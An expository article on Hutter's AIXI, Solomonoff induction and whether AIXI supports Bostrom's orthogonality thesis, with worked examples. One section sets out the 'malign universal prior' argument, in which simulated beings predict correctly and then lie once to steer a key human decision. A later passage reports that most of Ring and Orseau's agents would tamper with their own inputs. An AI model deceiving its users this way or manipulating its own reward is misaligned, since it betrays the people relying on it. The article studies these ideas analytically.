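# AIXI's separation of prediction from reward and the orthogonality of intelligence and goals

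## The orthogonality thesis and the appeal to AIXI

AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It uses Solomonoff induction to predict what it will receive next, and the formula for this prediction contains no goal. A second rule then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Running AIXI would take infinite computing power, so nobody can build it, and it serves as a reference case instead. Yudkowsky (2015), a long-time writer on the risks of advanced AI, called it the "perfect rolling sphere" of the theory of advanced agents, meaning that it is unrealistic but hard to do without for anyone who wants to understand messier cases.

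The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. It matters mostly as a reply to the common hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right morality by itself and then act on it. Defenders of the thesis have cited AIXI as a formal case in which intelligence and goals are separate, because AIXI's definition keeps the predictor apart from the quantity that the agent maximises.

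### Bostrom's statement of the thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." That is, one could in principle combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, each point represents a logically possible agent, and an agent's level of intelligence does not determine its final goal.

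A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than as a step towards something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which leaves out moral insight. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. This indifference may be irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Similarly, even if there are objective moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

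Bostrom compares the thesis with David Hume's theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Someone who believes it is raining goes back for an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Hume's theory, if correct, defeats the objection that great intelligence would lead to certain beliefs, for instance about what is good, and that these beliefs would produce matching motives.

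The thesis does not depend on Hume, however. Someone who thinks certain beliefs motivate can still accept it, because an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or because high intelligence might not bring those beliefs. Bostrom also allows for a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire, though its builders could still give it any goal they liked.

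He adds some caveats. A very simple system could not hold a very complex goal, because it would lack the memory. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he restricts the thesis to logical possibility. It does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, would be easy in practice, even for someone who already knew how to build the intelligence.

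### Agents, percepts and rewards

AIXI belongs to a general framework for describing agents, which a robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate. The agent is the program that steers the robot. The environment is everything the program deals with, including the floor, the furniture, the cat, and the robot's own wheels and sensors. At each step the program sends out an action, such as "turn left", and receives a percept. The percept consists of an observation, such as the bump sensor's reading, and a reward, which is a number. The manufacturer might set the reward to 1 whenever dirt passes the sensor at the mouth of the dust bag and to 0 otherwise.

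The history is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far. If *a* stands for an action and *e* for a percept, the history after three steps is *a*₁*e*₁*a*₂*e*₂*a*₃*e*₃. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. "Go straight, and turn right after a bump" is a policy, though it uses only the latest percept. A better policy would use the whole history to steer back to the corner where dirt tends to collect.

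*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI's setting in the same terms. Each action is a function of all earlier actions, observations and rewards, and each new observation and reward is a function of that history and the action just taken. So the environment can also have a memory. For example, a patch of floor that the robot has just cleaned yields no dirt on a second pass.

A reward is different from a utility function, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. The reward comes from outside the agent, as part of the percept, whereas a utility function belongs to the agent and assigns a value to whole histories or to states of the world. A robot vacuum cleaner with a utility function might assign 1 to a flat with a clean floor and 0 to any other flat, and it would have to infer from its observations whether the floor was clean. Maximising reward and maximising utility would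 usually lead to the same behaviour, but not if the robot found that it could earn more reward by tipping out its bag and vacuuming up the same dirt again.

As *The Problem with AIXI* summarises Hutter's definition, AIXI assigns starting weights to hypotheses by Solomonoff's method, shifts weight towards those that fit its observations and rewards, and outputs the action with the highest expected reward.

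### How Armstrong used AIXI

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for the thesis directly in his paper *General purpose intelligence*. He posted a full draft online in 2012 and asked for comments. He aimed it mainly at philosophers, and particularly wanted to challenge the assumption that a smart enough AI would find the right morality and all would be well.

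Armstrong first narrowed the thesis, which he thought was false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being an idiot, and an agent with that goal would be unlikely to become intelligent. Other goals are too complex, since no agent could function on any reasonable scale with a goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe. Armstrong excluded both kinds. He also did not argue that intelligence and goals can vary freely over time within one agent. He claimed only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. Lower levels of intelligence needed no separate argument, since an agent can always be made less capable.

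Armstrong used AIXI to argue for the extreme case, in which limits on computing power are ignored. For any given goal, he needed an algorithm that would pursue it with very high intelligence. He began by treating every goal as equivalent to maximising some utility function. Even a moral code made up of duties can be expressed this way, with a function worth 1 if the agent always makes the correct decision and 0 otherwise. He then cited Hutter for the result that AIXI is the best theoretical agent among maximisers of utility functions, up to a finite constant. Because AIXI is incomputable, he added two computable alternatives that he took to be comparably efficient: AIXItl, which limits the running time and length of the programs it considers, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, programs that rewrite themselves when they can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. "These methods work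 for whatever utility function is plugged into them," Armstrong wrote. He concluded that the thesis "seems trivially true" in the extreme theoretical case.

A reader commented under the draft that this was false, because AIXI as Hutter defined it can maximise only a sensory reward channel, not a utility function over a model of the environment. Armstrong thanked the reader for the correction and said he would see what he could rescue and what he had to rework. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a later paper by other researchers, states more bluntly that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks". Another commenter objected to the word "trivially" because nobody had shown that AIXItl or a Gödel machine would be intelligent even with unlimited resources.

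In the version published in *Analysis and Metaphysics*, Armstrong (2013) argues the point differently. AIXI now gets its goals through the reward signal. "Any measurable goal can be paired up with a reward signal," Armstrong writes, so the agent receives reward for bringing about the states that the goal calls for, and none for actions that fail to do so. AIXI is now the best agent among maximisers of reward signals, and it works with any reward signal. In a footnote to the word "measurable", Armstrong concedes that measuring a goal raises subtle problems, which he sets aside. He also adds another ideal agent, not based on AIXI, in which a supercomputer with arbitrarily large computing power and a decent grasp of physics sits outside the universe and advises an obedient agent inside it. He concludes that the thesis "seems true" in the extreme theoretical case.

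Armstrong still uses the phrase "trivially true" elsewhere in the published paper, but only for an AI that programmers build around a utility function they have written into it. He argues that the thesis holds trivially for such an AI because the programmers could substitute another function. He then drops the assumption that an AI has this design, since neural networks, genetic algorithms and human beings do not work that way.

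Armstrong posted the accepted text online in March 2013 under the title *Arguing orthogonality published form* and described its arguments as similar to the draft's. That is fair for the paper as a whole, but the AIXI step now covers fewer goals. In the draft it was supposed to cover every goal that can be written as a utility function, whereas in the published paper it covers only those that something can measure and turn into a number for the agent to receive. For the vacuum cleaner, "dirt enters the bag" qualifies immediately, "the floor is clean" qualifies only if a sensor can detect it, and "the household is content" would need a good deal more.

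### What the appeal to AIXI can support

People who cite AIXI in support of the orthogonality thesis may have different claims in mind. One, which is what Armstrong's narrowed thesis amounts to, is that for a given goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal is possible. Another is that an agent can keep its knowledge separate from its goals, so that a designer could change the goals without changing the knowledge. The most ambitious is that intelligence itself neither includes nor favours any particular final goal.

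The design claim predates Bostrom's paper. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) described reinforcement learning, which means training or building agents to maximise reward, as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. Armstrong's draft similarly describes the utility function as "packaged neatly and separately from the intelligence module", a phrase he left out of the published version. In theory, AIXI is a very clear example of this separation.

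Some critics take the design claim to be the thesis itself. *Orthogonality is Expensive*, for example, criticizes the idea of cleanly separating an agent's goals from its intelligence, on the grounds that this takes more computation. An agent with separate parts has to search for a good plan whenever it acts. An agent that has learned a policy for one goal can act after a single pass through its network, and it never has to learn features of the environment that don't affect its reward. This is a good reason to doubt that engineers will build agents structured like AIXI. It doesn't refute the existence claim, because an agent still has goals even if they are thoroughly mixed together with its knowledge.

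Even if every goal has some possible brilliant agent that pursues it, goal-neutrality doesn't follow, because nearly every practicable way of producing intelligence could still lead to the same small family of goals. One commenter on Armstrong's draft made roughly this argument, accepting that almost any pairing is possible in principle but expecting goals and intelligence to be strongly correlated in practice. Armstrong granted in the draft that by the time the first AIs were about to be built, people would know enough about the methods and the designers to expect particular goals. The orthogonality thesis also depends partly on Bostrom's definition of intelligence, since if intelligence is just skill at finding means to ends, it is unsurprising that it does not come with an end of its own.

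The existence claim is weaker than it may look, because it has the form "for every goal *G* there is some agent *A* such that *A* is highly intelligent and *A* pursues *G*". Different goals may require agents of entirely different designs, so the claim does not imply that any single agent could pursue every goal, still less that every agent could. A vacuum cleaner whose learned policy nobody can redirect to another task is therefore not a counterexample. To refute the claim, a critic would have to produce a goal that no highly intelligent agent of any design could have. That goal would also have to be of manageable complexity and not about the agent's own intelligence.

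The claim also does not require the agent to keep its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an artificial general intelligence might have reason to change its own utility function to cooperate and bargain better. Bostrom had already listed similar cases, such as an agent that makes honouring its commitments a final goal so that others will trust it. If such an agent rewrites its goal, a highly intelligent agent with the original goal still existed before the change.

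In the draft, Armstrong meant AIXI to be a single design that could take any utility function, which would have proved more than he needed. In the published argument, AIXI covers only the measurable goals, though an agent of a different design might still hold a goal that AIXI cannot. The phrase "can exist" limits the argument further. Armstrong distinguishes agents that can exist in theory from agents that people could build, and AIXI, which nobody can run, directly supports only a claim about the theoretical kind. To extend the claim to agents that could exist in the physical world, he needs an additional argument, about a super-agent that designs other agents. For agents that people could build, he does not claim to have proved the narrowed thesis and argues instead for a weaker one, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals.

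## Solomonoff induction as prediction without a goal

Solomonoff induction is the part of AIXI that contains no goal. It predicts how a sequence will continue, but it takes no actions and receives no rewards. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it mathematically rigorous a few years later. It works on sequences of 0s and 1s, which can encode more or less anything an agent could observe. At each step, the predictor receives the bits so far and gives a probability that the next bit will be a 1.

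### The universal prior

Bayesian prediction needs a set of hypotheses and a starting weight for each. Solomonoff's set contains every computer program that takes the bits so far and works out a probability for the next one. One very simple program always predicts a 1 with certainty. Another always gives 0 and 1 equal probability, as for a fair coin. Much longer programs might describe a physical world with a camera in it and predict the camera's signal.

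A program is a string of bits, and a program of length *L* gets the weight 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance of writing that exact program by tossing a fair coin *L* times. Because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, Solomonoff induction needs a fixed reference machine. This machine is a universal Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that can simulate any other computer. On this machine, no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. These starting weights make up the universal prior.

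The universal mixture, ξ, is the weighted average of what all the hypotheses predict. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of hypothesis *i*, and μᵢ(*x*) is the probability that this hypothesis gives to a string of bits *x*, then

ξ(*x*) = *w*₁μ₁(*x*) + *w*₂μ₂(*x*) + *w*₃μ₃(*x*) + …

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives each hypothesis the weight 2^(−*K*), where *K* is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies it. One can also define a prior as the probability that the reference machine's output begins with *x* when its program is a sequence of random coin tosses. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) shows that both constructions yield exactly the same class of priors.

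After a string *x*, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(*x* followed by 1) divided by ξ(*x*). Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that this gives the same answer as Bayesian updating, which multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to the latest bit, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The new weights form the posterior, and the next prediction is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the posterior.

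Suppose there are only two hypotheses, "always 1" with a 4-bit program and "fair coin" with a 2-bit program. Their starting weights are 1/16 and 1/4. Each 1 that arrives halves the weight of "fair coin" and leaves the weight of "always 1" unchanged.

| 1s seen so far | "Always 1", before rescaling | "Fair coin", before rescaling | Posterior for "always 1" | Chance of another 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
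| 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1/128 | 8/9 | 17/18 |
| 10 | 1/16 | 1/4096 | 256/257 | 513/514 |

After five 1s, "always 1" has eight times the weight of "fair coin", so its posterior is 8/9. The chance of another 1 is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18. If the next bit were 0, the posterior of "always 1" would drop to zero, and the predicted chance of a 1 would be 1/2 from then on.

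The full method considers infinitely many other programs, including one that prints five 1s and then only 0s. The probability of another 1 still tends to 1 as the run of 1s grows. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that this happens particularly fast because an endless run of 1s has a very short program.

### How quickly the predictor learns

The main mathematical fact about the universal mixture is called dominance. For every hypothesis *i* and every string *x*,

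ξ(*x*) ≥ *w*ᵢμᵢ(*x*).

The inequality holds because its right-hand side is one of the terms in the sum that defines ξ(*x*), and none of the other terms is negative. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* notes that the proof of convergence needs only this inequality.

The usual score for a prediction is log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came. The loss is zero for a bit predicted with certainty and one bit for a bit given probability 1/2. The losses along a sequence add up to −log₂ of the probability of the whole sequence. Dominance therefore ensures that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis *i* by at most −log₂ *w*ᵢ, which is the length of the program. Sterkenburg shows that this holds for every sequence, whatever its length or source. In the example with two hypotheses, the mixture's total loss on an endless run of 1s is about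 2.3 bits, within the limit of 4.

Solomonoff's convergence bound concerns data from an unknown source μ that some program can compute. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states it in terms of the divergence between the mixture and the source, meaning the extra log loss one expects from using the mixture's probabilities instead of the true ones. Measured with natural logarithms, the total divergence over an infinite future is at most

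ln(1/*w*) = *K*(μ) × ln 2.

For a source with a program of 100 bits, this comes to 100 × 0.693, or about 69.3. The divergence at each step is at least twice the squared gap between the predicted and the true probability of a 1, so the squared gaps add up to at most 34.7 on average. The prediction can therefore be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 3,470 steps, on average, out of infinitely many. If the source involves no chance, every wrong guess adds at least one bit of log loss, so the predictor makes at most 100 wrong guesses in total.

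The bound does not indicate when the errors occur. It also assumes that a program could compute the source, which Sterkenburg stresses is a substantive assumption about nature. The log loss result holds without this assumption because it only compares the mixture with other predictors. Even if the source is incomputable, the mixture does about as well as any computable predictor would.

Choosing a different reference machine changes the program lengths, and therefore the weights. But any universal machine can run programs written for another, given a translator. If the translator takes 30 bits, the source of 100 bits needs at most 130 on the new machine, and the bound rises from 69.3 to about 90.1. The same 30 bits cover every source, regardless of the amount of data. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that the reference machine is the only free parameter in Solomonoff's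 prior. Changing it alters the prediction bound only by a constant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the usual practice in the field is to prove only theorems that hold for every choice of machine. The constant can be large, so two machines may give very different predictions early on. The guarantee that changing machines alters the bound only by a constant also does not carry over to AIXI.

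No computer can carry out the method exactly. Sterkenburg shows why by adapting a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a program could learn to predict every computable sequence. A second program could then run the first at each step and output a bit to which the first gave a probability of 1/2 or less. The resulting sequence is computable, since a program produces it, yet the first program never learns to predict it.

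For the same reason, no program can list all and only the hypotheses that always finish their calculations. Levin's version includes programs that may run forever without producing their next output. A computer can then approximate ξ from below by running more programs for longer, but there is no general way to compute how close the approximation is.

### What it means for the predictor to have no goal

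The universal prior depends only on the lengths of programs, and the update depends only on the probabilities that those programs gave to the observed bits. Neither contains a utility function, a reward, or any other ranking of outcomes as better or worse. Two programs of equal length get the same prior weight even if one describes a miserable world and the other a happy one. The prior favors simplicity as an assumption about which hypotheses are likely to be true.

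Goals matter only when someone uses the predictions. Suppose each bit records whether a ferry ran that day, and the posterior gives a chance of 17/18 that it will run tomorrow. A traveller can rely on the ferry or take a detour by a slow road that is always open. If being stranded would be five times as bad as the detour, the ferry's expected loss is 5/18 of a detour, so it is the better choice. For someone on the way to a wedding, being stranded might be a hundred times as bad. The ferry's expected loss is then 100/18, or about 5.6 detours, so the road is better even though the posterior is the same.

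As the probabilities predicted by Solomonoff induction approach the true ones, the losses of someone who relies on them approach those of someone who knows the true source. This holds for any loss function, meaning any rule that assigns a penalty to each combination of choice and outcome. *The New AI* reports Hutter's result that Solomonoff's predictor makes essentially no more errors than any other predictor, even one that knows the true source, and mentions similar bounds for losses.

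The theorems use log loss to show that Solomonoff's predictor does well, but the predictor doesn't aim to minimize it. Sterkenburg introduces log loss only after defining the predictor, and the predictions would be the same without it. A system that did aim for low log loss might act differently when its predictions can affect what happens. For example, it might forecast a run on a bank because the forecast would cause the run and so prove correct. Solomonoff's formula computes a ratio from the data and the weights, with no step that compares the effects of different forecasts.

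### The argument that the universal prior is malign

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior might be "malign". He worried that if people used it for important decisions, intelligent beings inside the programs could influence its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in more detail.

The universal prior counts a program's length but ignores its running time, so a very short program can simulate a whole universe for trillions of years without penalty. Xu uses the example of the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to the state of their neighbours. He guesses that about 16 bytes could hold the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for which cell to read out as the prediction. His range is 10 to 1,000 bytes, far less than the million or more he thinks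 it would take to describe the circumstances of an important decision.

The argument's next assumption is that some of these simulated beings want to influence other universes. They discover that their physics is simple and realise that what happens in their world affects the universal prior. So they look for places where someone uses this prior to make an important decision, work out what that person has observed, and reproduce the observations in a part of their world that a simple program would read out. That program then predicts the person's data correctly and keeps its weight. When the decision depends on the next prediction, they change the output to suit themselves. For example, if someone were using the predictor to decide which program to run next, the beings could make the program they prefer look best.

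For this to work, the roundabout program must have a substantial weight compared with the straightforward one. The straightforward program isn't short either, because to predict a camera's signal it has to simulate our universe and specify where the camera is and how to read it. The beings have an advantage because they care only about observers who make important decisions with a prior that favours the beings' world. Xu tentatively suggests that between one universe in a million and one in a billion would use a suitable reference machine, and that one decision in a thousand would be important enough. Concentrating on those cases would give the beings an advantage of roughly 30 to 40 bits.

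Solomonoff's bound does not rule out such an attack, because it limits only the total error. Beings who predicted correctly for years and then lied once could stay well within that limit. Their program would lose its weight after the lie, but by then the person would have made the decision.

Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and later switches to lying need not be longer than one which only predicts correctly. He reasons that nobody has to write the switch into the program, because the beings decide to lie and their decision follows from the laws of their world. He also argues that civilisations with different aims might not cancel one another out, because a single simple universe could have most of the weight for a given decision, or because a hundred rivals could agree that each will act with a probability of 1%.

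*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like?* raises the harder problem that the beings can't know which part of their world the Turing machine reads. The machine's instructions for writing output are independent of its instructions for simulating a world, and the beings never see the output, so intelligence doesn't help them guess. Christiano answered in the comments that a program needs a very complicated instruction to read one particular camera on Earth. A civilisation could place its message in many spots that simpler instructions would pick out, such as the most energetic events in its universe, and ignore the instructions it can't affect. This is a good answer to the claim that the beings are helpless, but neither side calculated how much weight they would have.

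The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, objects that the beings live in computable worlds, so they can't calculate the universal prior, which is incomputable, or simulate anyone who uses it. They could therefore influence the prior but wouldn't understand its use well enough to benefit. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but such a substitute would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe would be too slow to influence it.

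One commenter replied that influence doesn't require a full simulation. An expert who advises a government alongside nine others can guess how to win its trust without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist then questioned whether we can learn much about beings who can only approximate the prior from a theory in which they have perfect access to it, since a small departure from an idealised model sometimes changes the behaviour completely. The objection doesn't rule out some influence, but it shows that the argument needs an account of what the beings can approximate and how well.

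In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) says he originally thought there was no attack to worry about, because if the best available method of prediction gives weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation, perhaps we should too. He changed his mind partly because Solomonoff induction gives no special weight to hypotheses in which a computer inside the world is doing the predicting. It treats data from a robot's camera as no more expected than data from the inside of a star, so the true hypothesis needs extra bits to specify where the camera is. A hypothesis involving a civilisation interested only in decision-makers can specify the location with fewer bits.

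Wyeth still doubts that the attack would succeed. The other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enough computing power for the simulations. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing universes they will never visit, and they may also have to coordinate with rivals. Even then, he argues, their hypothesis would not start with much more weight than the alternatives, and it would lose weight as the interventions it predicted failed to happen. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign "in practice".

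Others think the problem is more general. Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) describes an honest, superintelligent oracle that humanity asks whether to go to war with aliens. The oracle could reach a distorted answer by reasoning that it is probably in a simulation, without using Solomonoff's prior. A reviewer of Xu's post attributes the problem to any powerful reasoner that favours simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations. If they are right, replacing the universal prior with a faster or more practical one would not by itself remove the danger.

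### Goals inside a hypothesis

The goals in Christiano's argument belong to the beings that a hypothesis describes. A historian who has read Napoleon's orders may be confident that Napoleon will invade Russia without wanting him to. Similarly, a program gains weight in the universal mixture by fitting the data, and the desires of the beings it describes affect its weight only through the bits they cause it to output. Two equally short programs that have fitted the data perfectly have equal weight, even if they describe civilisations with opposite aims.

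If the malign-prior argument is correct, it shows that a predictor without a goal could give predictions that serve somebody's goals. A person who relied on those predictions might choose the action that the simulated beings preferred, even though the rule for choosing contained only that person's own aims. The predictor would still have no goal, because the prior and the update would contain no utility function, and the same data would produce the same posterior whatever the user wanted.

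## How AIXI adds reward to the predictor

Solomonoff induction needs two additions before it can control an agent. Its programs have to take the agent's actions into account, and a rule has to turn their predictions into a choice of action. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits both into one line. At step *k* of a life that lasts *m* steps, AIXI takes the action

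*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

Each *o* is an observation, each *r* is a reward, and each *q* is a program of length ℓ(*q*) in bits. The letters in round brackets after a maximum or sum show what it ranges over, and "arg max" picks the action that maximizes everything to its right. The last sum includes only programs that output the percepts *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ when the reference machine runs them with the actions *a*₁…*a*ₘ as input.

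### Belief, goal and planning

The sum at the far right, Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), represents AIXI's beliefs. Each program *q* in it is a hypothesis about the environment. It takes a sequence of actions and outputs the percepts that would follow. Shorter programs get more weight, as in Solomonoff induction. A program drops out of the sum as soon as it outputs a percept that differs from the one AIXI received, and this is the only way AIXI learns. The programs are deterministic, but they also cover environments that involve chance, because such an environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

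The bound on prediction errors carries over from Solomonoff induction. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) adapt Hutter's proof of it in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. The proof works for any sequence of actions, so the bound does not depend on what the agent is trying to achieve. But the bound covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes.

The square bracket, [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ], contains the goal, which is the sum of the rewards in one possible future, from the current step to the end of AIXI's life. Nothing else in the equation ranks one percept above another.

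The maxima and sums to the left of the bracket represent the agent's planning. They alternate because the agent receives a percept after each action and can use it to choose the next one. The calculation starts from the last step, *m*. For each history that could lead up to that step, one calculates the expected reward of every possible final action and keeps the highest. One then uses these values to compare the actions at the step before, and so on back to the present. Hutter likens this to minimax, in which a chess program alternates between its own best move and its opponent's best reply. AIXI averages over percepts instead of using an opponent's best reply.

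Planning is separate from both prediction and the goal. Tiger, a standard problem that Veness and colleagues use as a test, illustrates this. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. Opening the door to the gold brings a reward of 10, and opening the door to the tiger brings −100. Listening brings a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door with probability 0.85. Suppose the agent can also do nothing, for a reward of 0, and has three steps.

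At first, opening either door has an expected reward of −45. After the agent listens once, opening the door that seems safer has an expected reward of −6.5. If it listens twice and hears the same thing both times, the probability that it has the right door rises to about 0.97, and the expected reward of opening it rises to about 6.7. The two results agree with probability 0.745. So the plan to listen twice, open a door if the results agree, and otherwise do nothing has an expected reward of 0.745 × 6.7 − 2, or about 3.

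A planner that searches all three steps ahead finds this plan and starts by listening. A planner that searches only two steps ahead finds that listening reduces its reward and brings no gain within those steps, so it does nothing at every step and ends with a total reward of 0. The two planners have the same beliefs and available rewards, and differ only in how far ahead they search.

The split between a predictor and a quantity to be maximised therefore leaves out planning. Hutter names learning and planning as AIXI's two key elements, and Veness and colleagues divide the equation in the same way. Bostrom's definition of intelligence includes skill at planning, so the orthogonality thesis counts planning, like prediction, as part of intelligence. Like prediction, planning also doesn't depend on any particular goal, since the alternating maxima and sums would work in the same way if the square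 bracket contained some other quantity.

### Red and blue

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, left or right. One turns on a red light and the other a blue light. The agent has two remaining hypotheses, and it assigns a posterior probability of 0.8 to the one in which the left button turns on the red light and 0.2 to the one in which it turns on the blue light.

First, suppose the agent has its own utility function, which assigns 1 to red and 0 to blue. Pressing left has an expected utility of 0.8 and pressing right has 0.2, so the agent presses left. If someone swaps the values of red and blue, the expected utilities swap too, and the agent presses right. The posterior is the same in both cases, as in the ferry example.

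AIXI receives its reward in the percept along with the colour, not from an editable utility function of this kind, so its hypotheses have to predict both colour and reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes each hypothesis as a combination of the environment's dynamics and a reward function. AIXI gives more weight to simple reward functions, as it does to simple dynamics. Before it has received any reward, it therefore assigns a higher probability to "red always gives reward" than to "red gives reward every seventh time".

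With the two buttons, AIXI has to consider four hypotheses. Suppose AIXI's past experience of coloured lights supports a probability of 0.9 that one particular colour brings reward, independent of which button turns on which light.

| Hypothesis | Button that pays | Posterior if red has paid so far | Posterior if blue has paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left yields red, and red pays | Left | 0.72 | 0.08 |
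| Left yields red, and blue pays | Right | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Left yields blue, and red pays | Right | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Left yields blue, and blue pays | Left | 0.02 | 0.18 |

If a correct press gives a reward of 1, the expected reward of pressing left is the total posterior probability of the hypotheses in which left is correct. This is 0.74 if red has given the reward so far and 0.26 if blue has, so AIXI presses left in the first case and right in the second. The rule "maximise summed reward" is the same in both cases and only the posterior differs, so AIXI's beliefs determine which colour it pursues.

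Similarly, a taxi driver who works only for money heads for the airport after learning that airport trips pay well, and would go elsewhere if the fares changed. In Bostrom's terms, the airport is not the driver's final goal, just as red is not AIXI's. This distinction matters for Armstrong's published argument, which pairs each measurable goal with a reward signal. Different signals lead AIXI to pursue different things, but strictly speaking it pursues all of them as means to reward.

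AIXI is also harder to redirect than an agent with its own utility function. A designer can change that agent's next press by swapping two numbers in the function. With AIXI, the designer has to change which light brings reward and then wait for the agent to find out. Suppose red has brought reward 50 times in a row and then stops. The first red light without reward rules out every program in which red always brings reward. The remaining programs include "red brings reward 50 times, and then blue does" and "red brings reward every time except the 51st", and AIXI's next press depends on their weights. Under the design claim, someone could change an agent's goals without changing its knowledge, but what AIXI pursues changes only when its knowledge does.

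### Four agents with one predictor

Other researchers have kept AIXI's predictor and planner and replaced the reward with a utility function. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), define a general agent that picks the action with the highest expected sum of future utilities. A horizon function sets how much each future step counts. The four agents they derive from it differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

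| Agent | Utility of a history | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | All steps up to a fixed number ahead, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the agent reaches its goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | All steps up to a fixed number ahead, equally |
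| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the probability that the prior gave to the history | Only the step a fixed number ahead |

The reward-seeking agent is AIXI if it uses the universal prior. The goal-seeking agent can have any goal whose achievement it could confirm from its observations alone, and it prefers to reach that goal sooner. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to bring about a history that initially seemed improbable, because such a history rules out as many environments as possible.

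The same forecast can lead these agents to opposite choices. Suppose the predictor is certain that one screen will stay blank and expects another to show one of eight equally likely pictures. The prediction-seeking agent watches the blank screen, where it will be right every time instead of once in eight. The knowledge-seeking agent watches the pictures, because seeing any one of them will reduce the probability of its history to an eighth of its previous value.

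The prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents use the predictor both to forecast the results of their actions and to calculate their utility. The predictor itself does not refer to any goal, but a different prior would change what these agents value as well as what they expect. Ring and Orseau separate the two uses by defining a version of the prediction-seeking agent that plans with knowledge of the true environment but still earns its utility by predicting with the original prior.

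In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) places the knowledge-seeking agent "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". The agent acts, which Solomonoff induction does not, but it doesn't need the teacher that supplies AIXI's rewards.

None of the four agents is computable, so Ring and Orseau used arguments and a few proofs to work out how they would behave. They concluded that all but the knowledge-seeking agent would constantly use a device for altering their own inputs. The agents share a predictor by definition, so the comparison shows that one predictor can be combined with very different goals in theory, but not whether this works in a program that people can run.

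### MC-AIXI-CTW

Running something like AIXI requires approximating both its beliefs and its planning. In a version of the arcade game Pac-Man with four actions and 2^16 possible observations, a full search only four steps ahead would have 2^72 branches, or about 4.7 × 10^21, even without counting the different rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness and colleagues describe as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI, uses separate algorithms for prediction and planning. It predates the rise of large neural networks and is now mainly of historical interest.

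The predictor uses context tree weighting, a method from data compression. It predicts each bit of the next percept from the most recent bits of the history, up to 96 of them in these tests. It averages over many tree-shaped models that differ in which of those bits they use, and gives simpler models more weight. Each percept includes the reward, so the predictor predicts that too. In Pac-Man, each percept has 16 bits for the observation and 8 for the reward.

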